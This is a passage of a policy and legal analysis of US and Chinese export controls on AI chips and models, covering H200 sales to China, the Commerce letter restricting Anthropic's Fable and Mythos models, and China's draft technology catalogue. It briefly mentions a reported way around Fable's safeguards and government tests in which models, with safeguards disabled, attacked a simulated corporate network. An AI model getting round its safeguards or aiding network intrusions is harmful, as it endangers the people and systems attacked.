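BIS counts shipments to American customers from the chip's commercial launch to the date of the application. If, hypothetically, Nvidia had shipped 1,000,000 H200s to American customers by then, at 15,824 TPP each, the total would be about 15.8 billion TPP. Exports to China could reach half that, 7.9 billion TPP or 500,000 chips. If 200,000 had already gone to China, a new application could cover at most 300,000 more. Every further 100,000 sold in the United States would raise the ceiling by 50,000.

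The cap is generous for an old chip because it counts purchases from launch. Even if American customers have moved on to Blackwell and stopped buying H200s, their past purchases still count, so China could buy far more H200s in a given year than the United States did. The cap also applies to each product separately, so AMD's MI325X, which qualifies for the same review, has its own allowance.

The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States. The second promise is hard to verify. Nvidia had largely wound down production of the H200's generation to concentrate on Blackwell, but by March 2026 it was restarting H200 manufacturing, as Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*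 (2026) reported. The two generations use closely related manufacturing processes, so BIS would have to judge what the factory would have made instead of H200s.

Other conditions concern the buyer. The chips must not go to military users or companies on the Entity List, and those users must not get remote access to them. The application must also describe the buyer's physical security. If the buyer rents out the chips, the seller must verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications, but it would struggle to observe a Chinese cloud company copying the weights inside China.

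The laboratory test before export can detect whether a seller is shipping faster chips than the license allows, but it can't show how the buyer will use them. Because the test must take place in the United States, the government can also use it to collect its money.

### A tariff on chips that are only passing through

The January rule does not mention a payment. The 25 percent comes from a separate proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed the day before the rule took effect. The proclamation relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (White House, 2026) presents the measure as support for the American semiconductor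 industry.

The tariff applies to a narrow set of chips that are not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026). Nvidia has the H200 made in Taiwan, brings it into the United States for testing, pays the tariff, and then exports it to China. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out (EY, 2026).

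The US government's share of H200 sales is legally an import tax, although Trump announced it as a share of revenue. The two amounts may differ because customs officers charge the tariff on the chip's declared value at import, not on the price the Chinese buyer pays. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

Charging a company for permission to export faces two legal obstacles. The Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied that ban to a federal harbor charge on exporters, because the charge depended on the value of the cargo, not on the exporter's use of the port. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids any fee for submitting, processing or considering a license application.

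The 15 percent share of H20 revenue is the more legally vulnerable of the two arrangements. Like the harbor charge, it depended on the value of the sale, and the government announced it while deciding on Nvidia's licenses. Nvidia's agreement to pay is a weak defense because the company could not lawfully sell the chips without a license. A defender could also argue that a share of later sales is not a fee for considering an application. A better argument is that the constitutional ban on export taxes might not cover chips that went from Taiwan to China without entering the United States.

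The H200 tariff avoids the fee problem because customs officers collect it under a different law. It is also, on its face, a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. Opponents can argue that the chips enter the country only because the export license requires it, and that taxing goods meant to leave, with no refund when they do, is in effect an export tax. The government can answer that importers have long paid duty on goods they later re-export, and that refunds are a benefit Congress chose to give.

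The use of Section 232 is also questionable, because a chip that only stops at an American laboratory on its way to China hardly competes with American products. According to National Law Review (2026), Trump's justification is that the duty should apply to imports that do not help build up the American technology supply chain. The tariff looks easier to defend than the 15 percent share, but the courts may never rule on either, because Nvidia, the company with the clearest right to sue, lobbied for the sales.

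### How China held back the purchases

China began objecting to the H20 after members of the U.S. Congress proposed requiring tracking features in AI chips. The Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, and Nvidia denied that it did. The authorities also told Chinese companies not to buy the chip, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *英伟达披露过去一个季度向中国出售少量H200晶片*.

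On September 15, 2025, China's antitrust regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the conditions on which China approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Those conditions included fair treatment of Chinese customers. In the regulator's view, Nvidia broke them by offering China degraded products to comply with American export controls, which prohibited it from selling its best chips there.

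The H200 was a harder case for Beijing because Chinese chips could not match it. Officials held emergency meetings in December 2025 and considered requiring companies to buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200. They asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s the companies needed and for what, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. In January, officials let the three companies buy more than 400,000 in total.

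By May the buyers had pulled back after new guidance from their government. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, drawing on Reuters, links this to unspecified changes on the American side. It also reports a worry in Beijing that the chips could have hidden vulnerabilities, since they pass through American territory on their way to China so that Washington can collect its tariff.

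In July, Chinese officials reportedly offered a narrower bargain in which companies could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but were expected to favor Chinese processors for running them. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes about 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports.

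### How many chips Nvidia sold

Neither government has published totals, so the numbers come mostly from unnamed sources.

| 2026 | What the United States allowed | What China allowed or received |
|---|---|---|
| January | Case-by-case review begins | Permission for three companies to buy more than 400,000 |
| February | First licenses, for small amounts | No reported deliveries |
| May | Ten approved companies, with up to 75,000 chips each | No deliveries |
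| July | Kessler, the head of BIS, calls the volumes negligible | Total approvals that might stay below 200,000 |
| August | Licenses for more chips than Nvidia has shipped | About 10,000 each approved for ByteDance and Tencent |
| November | Licenses remain, but Nvidia stops shipping | About 10,000 each obtained by several large internet companies |

The American limit in May allowed sales of 750,000 chips if every approved company bought its full allotment. Reported deliveries through approved channels total tens of thousands. Small quantities also arrived through intermediaries.

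Nvidia's accounts provide a second check. H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its $89.0 billion data center revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026, or under $890 million. In the next quarter, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200. At an assumed $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 96,000 chips.

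These sales are too small to account for the chips in Hong Kong. The two quarters total about $3.3 billion at most, or less than $5,500 for each of 600,000 chips, which is a small fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or it may have sold the chips to server makers outside China. The reported figure, which came from two unnamed people, could also be wrong.

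On November 17, 2026, Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason. BIS had announced its new rule on data centers abroad the day before, and Jensen Huang, the loudest advocate of the sales, had left as chief executive the previous week. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the board also created a committee on national security and export controls. The analyst Dilin Wu, quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, suggested that the company wanted to reassure regulators.

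The halt cost Nvidia little, because the $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of its revenue that quarter. China had already largely refused deliveries, according to the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong was $7.9 billion in the quarter ending in July 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier. At least $7 billion of that came from products other than the H200, such as chips for gaming and workstations. Since then, as with the H20, demand has moved to a weaker product that the export rules permit. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia fills these orders, they will be worth more than ten times its H200 sales to China so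 far.

### Dependence or computing power

Supporters of the sales want Chinese companies to keep relying on American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips would have to adapt it to switch to Huawei's. A ban forces them to do this and gives Huawei customers and income. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Nvidia, which has a financial interest in the sales, makes the same case, saying that its exclusion from China's data centers has helped competitors attract developers.

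Prices are good evidence that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. But Beijing decides how many chips these companies can buy. It can steer them toward Nvidia for training, where domestic chips are weakest, and toward Chinese processors for running models, which would reserve a large market for Huawei. Sales on those terms would relieve China's shortage without creating much lasting dependence on Nvidia.

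Opponents argue that the chips supply the computing power China lacks. A company with the full American allotment of 75,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 39 days, if the chips averaged 40 percent of their maximum speed. With the 10,000 that several companies received, the same run would take more than nine months. The full allotment also has about 99 times the computing power that a foreign data center can now rent to Chinese companies without a BIS license.

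Kessler called the volumes negligible, which was fair for the chips delivered by July, but the licenses allowed far more. The Chinese government did more than the US government to limit deliveries, and it could change its policy.

Whether the January conditions would have been enough depends on what the controls are for. A cap tied to American purchases and the sale of a chip two generations old both make sense if the aim is to keep China behind the United States. But if the aim is to deny the Chinese military or Chinese developers a particular capability, the total number of chips matters more than the ratio, and the cap lets that total grow with American sales.

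The sales also weaken the American case to allies. Washington asks the Dutch and Japanese governments to give up sales of chipmaking machines, arguing that China's access to advanced computing endangers their common security. An ally can reasonably ask why the danger becomes acceptable when an American company sells the chips and the US Treasury takes a quarter of their value. The Dutch trade minister has complained of this double standard while lobbying against the MATCH Act.

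A conditional sale can be consistent with a security control, because licensing is meant to separate acceptable exports from dangerous ones. Customer checks and the ban on military users serve that purpose, but the tariff does not, because paying duty on a chip doesn't make it less useful to a weapons laboratory. The promises to put American customers first look more like industrial policy, and Kevin Wolf had warned Congress that allies would not join controls meant to help American industry. The Netherlands has still kept its own controls on ASML's machines, and has used the H200 sales mainly to argue against tightening them further.

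## United States controls on AI models: the weights rule of 2025 and the Anthropic letter of 2026

An AI developer, unlike Nvidia, can supply foreign customers without shipping hardware, either by sending a copy of the model's weights or by running the model on its own servers. The United States issued a rule controlling exports of weights in January 2025 and restricted access to two models in June 2026. Neither control is in force today.

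### Classification 4E091

BIS created the weights control in the same January 2025 rule that sorted countries into tiers for AI chips. The control, listed as 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models," according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It applied to a model if the developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it and had not published the weights. According to National Law Review, the count included pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, and the later training that refines it.

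Developers can easily apply a threshold like this because they know how much computing power they have used. But it doesn't measure what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold starts to miss models as capable as those it once covered.

Sending controlled weights to any country would have required a license. BIS would have presumed approval for the favored countries and denial for all others, so an American developer could have expected permission to run its model on servers in Ireland but not in India. People in India could still have used the model on American servers, because the weights would have stayed in the United States. BIS also exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in favored countries from the deemed-export requirement.

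The control had its own foreign direct product rule, which extended it to models trained abroad on advanced American chips. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi that trained a large enough model on Nvidia processors would have needed an American license to send the weights to another country, even if no American had worked on the model.

Open-weight models were exempt because American export regulations do not cover published software and technology. A company that modified an open-weight model could become subject to the control if it did enough further training. Oddly, a developer would have needed a license to give its weights to one customer in India but not to publish them for the whole world. The exemption also meant that the control could protect only abilities that open models did not yet have.

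BIS never enforced any of this, because it suspended the weights control in May 2025 along with the rest of the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule until BIS formally rescinded it. Holland & Knight list 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule among the provisions that BIS removed on November 19, 2026. So when the Commerce Department restricted access to AI models in June 2026, the weights control was suspended but still in the regulations.

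### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who acted after the government learned of a reported way around Fable's safeguards. The letter's main requirement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that until further notice Anthropic obtain a license before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

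The letter covered many people inside the United States. The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organization not incorporated in the country. Anthropic therefore needed a license to give access to a French engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, or to its own foreign employees. Read literally, the letter also covered an American who logged in from Paris, because it applied to destinations as well as people.

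That evening Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and companies that had built Fable into their own software would have faced the same problem if Anthropic had left it running. National Law Review warned that foreign employees might unknowingly use a restricted model through a sales tool or coding program that sent requests to it automatically.

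On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Fable stayed restricted, as did Mythos for organizations the administration had not approved. On June 30 a third letter removed the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

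According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would give officials early access to its most advanced models, assign staff to help test them, and report significant misuse quickly. Governments often attach conditions to an export license, but Anthropic accepted these conditions so that it would no longer need one.

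### The legal grounds

BIS has usually sent is-informed letters about particular foreign buyers, such as Chinese chipmakers, and has often followed them with a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. An analysis on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown says Lutnick cited two powers, one over emerging technologies and one over diversion to foreign military intelligence.

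The emerging-technology power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites an expert who believes the department had never used the power before. It seems suited to a new kind of product that no control list covers, but the act also sets out an interagency and public notice process for identifying such technologies. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). He could answer that an interim control is meant to come before a permanent rule, but that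 would not necessarily explain imposing one before anyone had identified the technology.

The military-intelligence power comes from BIS's regulations, which allow the agency to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that he feared the models would reach such users, and Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for his concern in public reports of the models' hacking abilities. However, the regulation covers a limited set of countries, while the letter required a license even for someone outside them, such as a nurse in Norway. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

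The government's best reply is that blocking a few countries would not work, because an intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere under a false name. But the same is true of most online services, so this argument would justify a worldwide license requirement for many of them. It also applies to an account that an American opens on a foreign government's behalf, which the letter did not restrict.

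### Is access to a running model an export?

Both powers cover only exports, re-exports and transfers. To use either power when a person in Toronto types a question and gets an answer, the government has to show that Anthropic has exported something. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) considers whether the export might be the weights, the answers, or access itself.

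The weights are the easiest item to justify controlling, because they are the technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers who would have to fix the security problem.

A model's answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model explained to a foreign user how to build a controlled cyberweapon, that answer could be an export. This theory would support blocking certain answers. It could support blocking the whole model only if the developer's filters did not work, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether they did. The letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

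Lutnick's order therefore seems to depend on treating access itself as an export, which contradicts BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The advice covered remote software as well as computing power, and the three opinions containing it were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Fable's users receive text but never see the model's weights, design or source code.

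A 2016 BIS rule makes the government's position even harder to defend. The letter treated foreign nationals in the United States as recipients of deemed exports, which require a "release" of technology. BIS explained in the rule that a release must reveal something about the technology and that potential access is not enough.

The government could reply that heavy use of a model does reveal something about it. In distillation, a developer asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export.

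The comparison is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. Even so, distillation requires far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so it is a better argument for restricting bulk use than for requiring a license before a foreigner can ask a single question.

Mayer Brown infers from the Remote Access Security Act, the pending bill that would let BIS control remote use, that legislators think the agency lacks this power. The inference is reasonable but not strong, since only one chamber has passed the bill and legislators sometimes write laws to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

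BIS's data center rule of November 2026 also restricts remote use, but it has a firmer legal basis than the Anthropic letter because it controls a physical export, requiring a license to send chips to a foreign data center. Anthropic ships nothing when it uses servers in the United States to answer a question. A court could uphold the data center rule and still reject the claim that access to a model is an export.

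The claim came before one court. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. He lifted the license requirement a week later, which ended most of what the company had asked the court to stop.

### The case for acting quickly

The government had good reasons not to begin with a public rule. Anthropic had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and if the security problem was serious, attackers could have exploited it long before officials finished collecting comments. A detailed public explanation might also have shown attackers where to look. BIS had given a similar defense for imposing its 2022 chip controls suddenly.

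David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials sent the letter only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was and called the order a misunderstanding. Lutnick then used his discretion to restore access in stages as the talks progressed. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the department's record by citing how much it had done in two weeks.

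Officials also had few other tools. An executive order of June 2 had told agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers could give them up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. Compliance Week notes that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that officials fall back on emergency controls and private pressure because the United States has no standard process for evaluating advanced models and no proportionate remedies.

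Urgency can justify skipping public notice for a few days, but it is a weaker reason for publishing no criteria afterward, when the department had time to negotiate with Anthropic daily. The House members asked what standard the models had failed, whether other companies' models would meet it, and who would decide when to restore access. Without answers, other developers could not tell whether they might receive a similar letter.

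The lack of criteria also made it difficult to rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year, the administration had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But on June 26 Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners.

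Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to create a transparent process based on technical evidence. Rozenshtein also argues that any licensing system for advanced models should come from Congress.

### How allies reacted

The June 12 letter made no exception for allies, although the suspended weights rule had given 18 of them better terms. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, a few days later, President Emmanuel Macron warned that his country would not buy models from American companies if "overnight, you can just flip the switch," DW reported. To regain access, he led talks with other leaders and technology executives about providing advanced models through "trusted partners," according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Lutnick used the same phrase on June 26, but for a list of American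 institutions.

According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), politicians who agree on little else called for Europe to have its own AI, including presidential candidate Gabriel Attal of Macron's party, Jordan Bardella of the French far right, and the Dutch politician Geert Wilders.

Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that Washington had used a "kill switch" against Europe. He thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or been disproportionate, but was not aimed at allies. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost the models too. But this does not address Macron's complaint, because a French bank that depends on an American model has the same problem whether Washington cuts it off deliberately or by accident.

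Allied companies may also lose access because of their business ties. Semafor reports that American officials had worried that Anthropic gave Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

The shutdown also undercut the Trump administration's policy of promoting American AI exports. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, warns that the policy already faced growing interest in national AI systems and frustration with American technology companies.

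Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, expects buyers to worry that the government might also cut off access to models from OpenAI and Google. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), he calls this "a big advantage to open models," and says that export controls always encourage buyers to develop other suppliers. His argument is strongest for customers who can accept a less capable model, since those who need the best one may have no alternative for now.

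### Dependence on access that Washington can revoke

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) extends these worries to national security. Attackers already use advanced AI models to break into computer networks, and defenders increasingly need them to find and repair weaknesses. If a foreign government can withdraw those models without notice, a country that relies on them has a gap in its defenses. A contract with the developer offers little protection, because the developer has to obey its own government.

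They say the danger will grow, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as old software and default passwords. The June shutdown was also limited. It lasted 18 days, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models. It showed that Washington can cut off a model at short notice, but gave little evidence of how much damage a longer or broader cutoff would do.

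Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI models to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterward kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though most of its governments were American allies. The comparison explains why allies might duplicate a service they can already use, but keeping their own AI model competitive would be harder. A leading model soon falls behind newer ones, while a navigation satellite remains useful for years, and the cost of training at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. The United States and China also control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models.

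Most countries, then, cannot train leading models independently. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend the more modest steps of running models on domestic servers, sharing computing facilities with neighboring countries, training and keeping skilled people, and negotiating guarantees of access. A guarantee would be useful only if it bound the American government as well as the company, and the GPS case suggests that allies may not fully trust even such a guarantee.

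They also recommend open-weight models as insurance, because nobody can switch off a copy that a hospital or ministry has already downloaded. Tests by British and American government institutes in July 2026 indicate how much capability a country would give up by relying on one. The institutes had models attack a simulated corporate network, a task with 32 steps. China's open-weight Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models finished in six or seven. The testers had disabled the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got those results.

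The leading open-weight models come mainly from China, which creates another dependency. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the Peterson Institute, warn that Beijing could restrict future releases, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Countries could keep the versions they had already downloaded, but those would gradually become outdated.

### What American rules cover now

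No American rule now specifically requires a license to export model weights, and none treats ordinary access to a running model as an export. General export rules might still apply to unpublished weights if, for example, a developer sent them to a company on the Entity List.

The November data center rule can indirectly restrict access to models, because its threshold also counts chips that a foreign data center's customers use to train or supply models for Chinese companies. The rule does not cover a Chinese company that uses a model on servers in the United States.

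Developers and the government also have informal arrangements. Fortune (2026) argues that the United States essentially runs a licensing system for advanced models while officially denying it, and that officials are making up the rules as they go. Companies can in principle refuse to share their models before release or to limit their first customers to an approved list. But they know that the Commerce Department can send another letter, and that the one it sent to Anthropic took effect immediately.

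Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable alternative that would not need a new law. BIS could use 0Y521, its temporary classification for items its main list does not yet cover, to publish the technical characteristics that make a model a security concern. Developers would then know before a release whether they might need a license. This would clarify which models BIS wanted to control, but a court might still find that answering a foreign customer's question is not an export.

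## China's draft controls on AI models and chip designs

China has drafted a standard for when its developers need a license to export an AI model, while American developers still have no published standard. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled know-how. The proposal, known as Announcement 48, is still a draft, but an accompanying duty to register exports took effect the same day.

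### What the catalogue controls

China has three main lists of controlled exports. Two cover dual-use items, and the third is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, translated after the July 2025 revision. Exporters need a license for restricted technologies and may not export prohibited ones. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the catalogue is based on China's foreign trade law and technology trade regulations, outside the dual-use system. A technology therefore doesn't need a military use to be listed, and the October draft also covers solar cells and gene therapies.

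MOFCOM has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and not every revision tightened it. The 2023 revision cut it from 164 entries to 134, according to *因时而变*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024). In August 2020, however, the ministry added speech recognition and personalized recommendation while the first Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the new entries could cover ByteDance's technology.

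The draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and require a license for 26. Among the AI entries, 6 are prohibited and 17 restricted, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The prohibited ones fall into four groups:

- technology for generating malicious code that adapts to evade detection and could attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems
- large models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data"
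- high-performance AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own, when they serve those same sensitive systems
- accurate detectors of faked media, when their main use is securing data that crosses China's borders

The restricted entries include the core technology of frontier models, chip designs, AI that finds software vulnerabilities, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. They also include voice identification and translation for Chinese and minority languages.

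The comment period closed on November 15. No final text had appeared by December 3, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposals.

### The registration duty

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires exporters to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party become the owner or actual controller of technology in China. The ministry can require registration in other cases. Exporters must also register exports that had begun by October 16 but were not complete. Companies judge for themselves whether a listing covers their technology and report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value.

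Registration is a filing rather than a request for approval, according to National Law Review (2026), so it does not by itself let the ministry refuse an export. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier revision of the catalogue that included a registration requirement, and argues that Beijing is collecting data to decide what to license. MOFCOM similarly says it wants to understand the demand for these exports and guard against risks.

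Within a week, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing (ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). The government had an interest in publicizing two quick successes, and they are weak evidence of how it would treat a release it disliked.

### Three tests for a frontier model

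The draft would require a license to export the core technology of a large model. That technology includes the weights, saved copies from key points in training, source code, architecture, and methods for speeding up training or use. A model is covered if it passes any one of three tests:

1. Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose learned values are the weights.
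3. It ranks in the global top ten when the developer exports it.

No released Chinese model had met the computing test by October 20. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. A rule that used only the American threshold would have covered none of these models. Four meet the parameter test: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

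The two tests give such different results because Chinese developers, who are short of chips, often build "mixture of experts" models. These have many parameters but use only a small share of them on each piece of text. The computing power needed for training depends mainly on that active share:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. If Alibaba hypothetically trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the training would have taken 6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed about 4.3 × 10^26, more than four times the threshold of 10^26. To reach the threshold with 95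 billion active parameters, Alibaba would need about 175 trillion tokens.

ChinaTalk notes that a developer could avoid the test by keeping its model just below two trillion parameters. Models kept below that size would fall behind if larger ones keep performing better. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

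The ranking test can apply to smaller models. The ranking may concern overall performance, a specialized ability, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests a model receives worldwide, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters. A trial version reached the global top three by usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to *美团发布LongCat-2.0大模型，总参数规模1.6万亿，全程由国产算力训练* (2026). If MOFCOM accepts OpenRouter's figures, LongCat could need a license because of its usage ranking.

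A top-ten cutoff stays current as models improve, unlike a fixed number, but a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model will fall within it. A model might rank eleventh when the company signs a contract and ninth when it delivers the weights.

### One model, four routes abroad

Suppose Moonshot trains a three-trillion-parameter successor to Kimi K3 in China. The model meets the parameter test, so its weights are a restricted technology. Whether Moonshot needs a license then depends on how it offers the model to foreign users.

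Moonshot keeps the model on servers in China, and customers abroad send it questions through an app, a website or their own software. They receive its output but not its weights. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints answers in which MOFCOM says the controls on large models do not cover this kind of service. The ministry thus rejects, for Chinese companies, the theory behind the American letter to Anthropic in June, which treated access to a running model as an export. MOFCOM also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a user's device, but does not define the word.

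If a bank in Jakarta wanted to run Moonshot's model on its own computers, Moonshot would keep the intellectual property but still need an ordinary license, because the bank would get the weights. Under China's existing rules for restricted technology, an exporter must obtain a letter of intent from the authorities before serious negotiations and then apply for the license. Moonshot would also need a license to let an American cloud company host the model. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute expects the requirements to delay or prevent some of these partnerships (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

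**Deployment on foreign servers.** If Moonshot copies the model to Singapore to give local customers faster answers, this is an export because the weights leave China, even though customers see only an interface. Moonshot may qualify for an automatic license if it owns the servers. The draft is less clear about rented servers, which many Chinese companies use in Southeast Asia. In that case, Moonshot could need a Chinese license for the weights while the company that owns the servers needs an American one for the chips.

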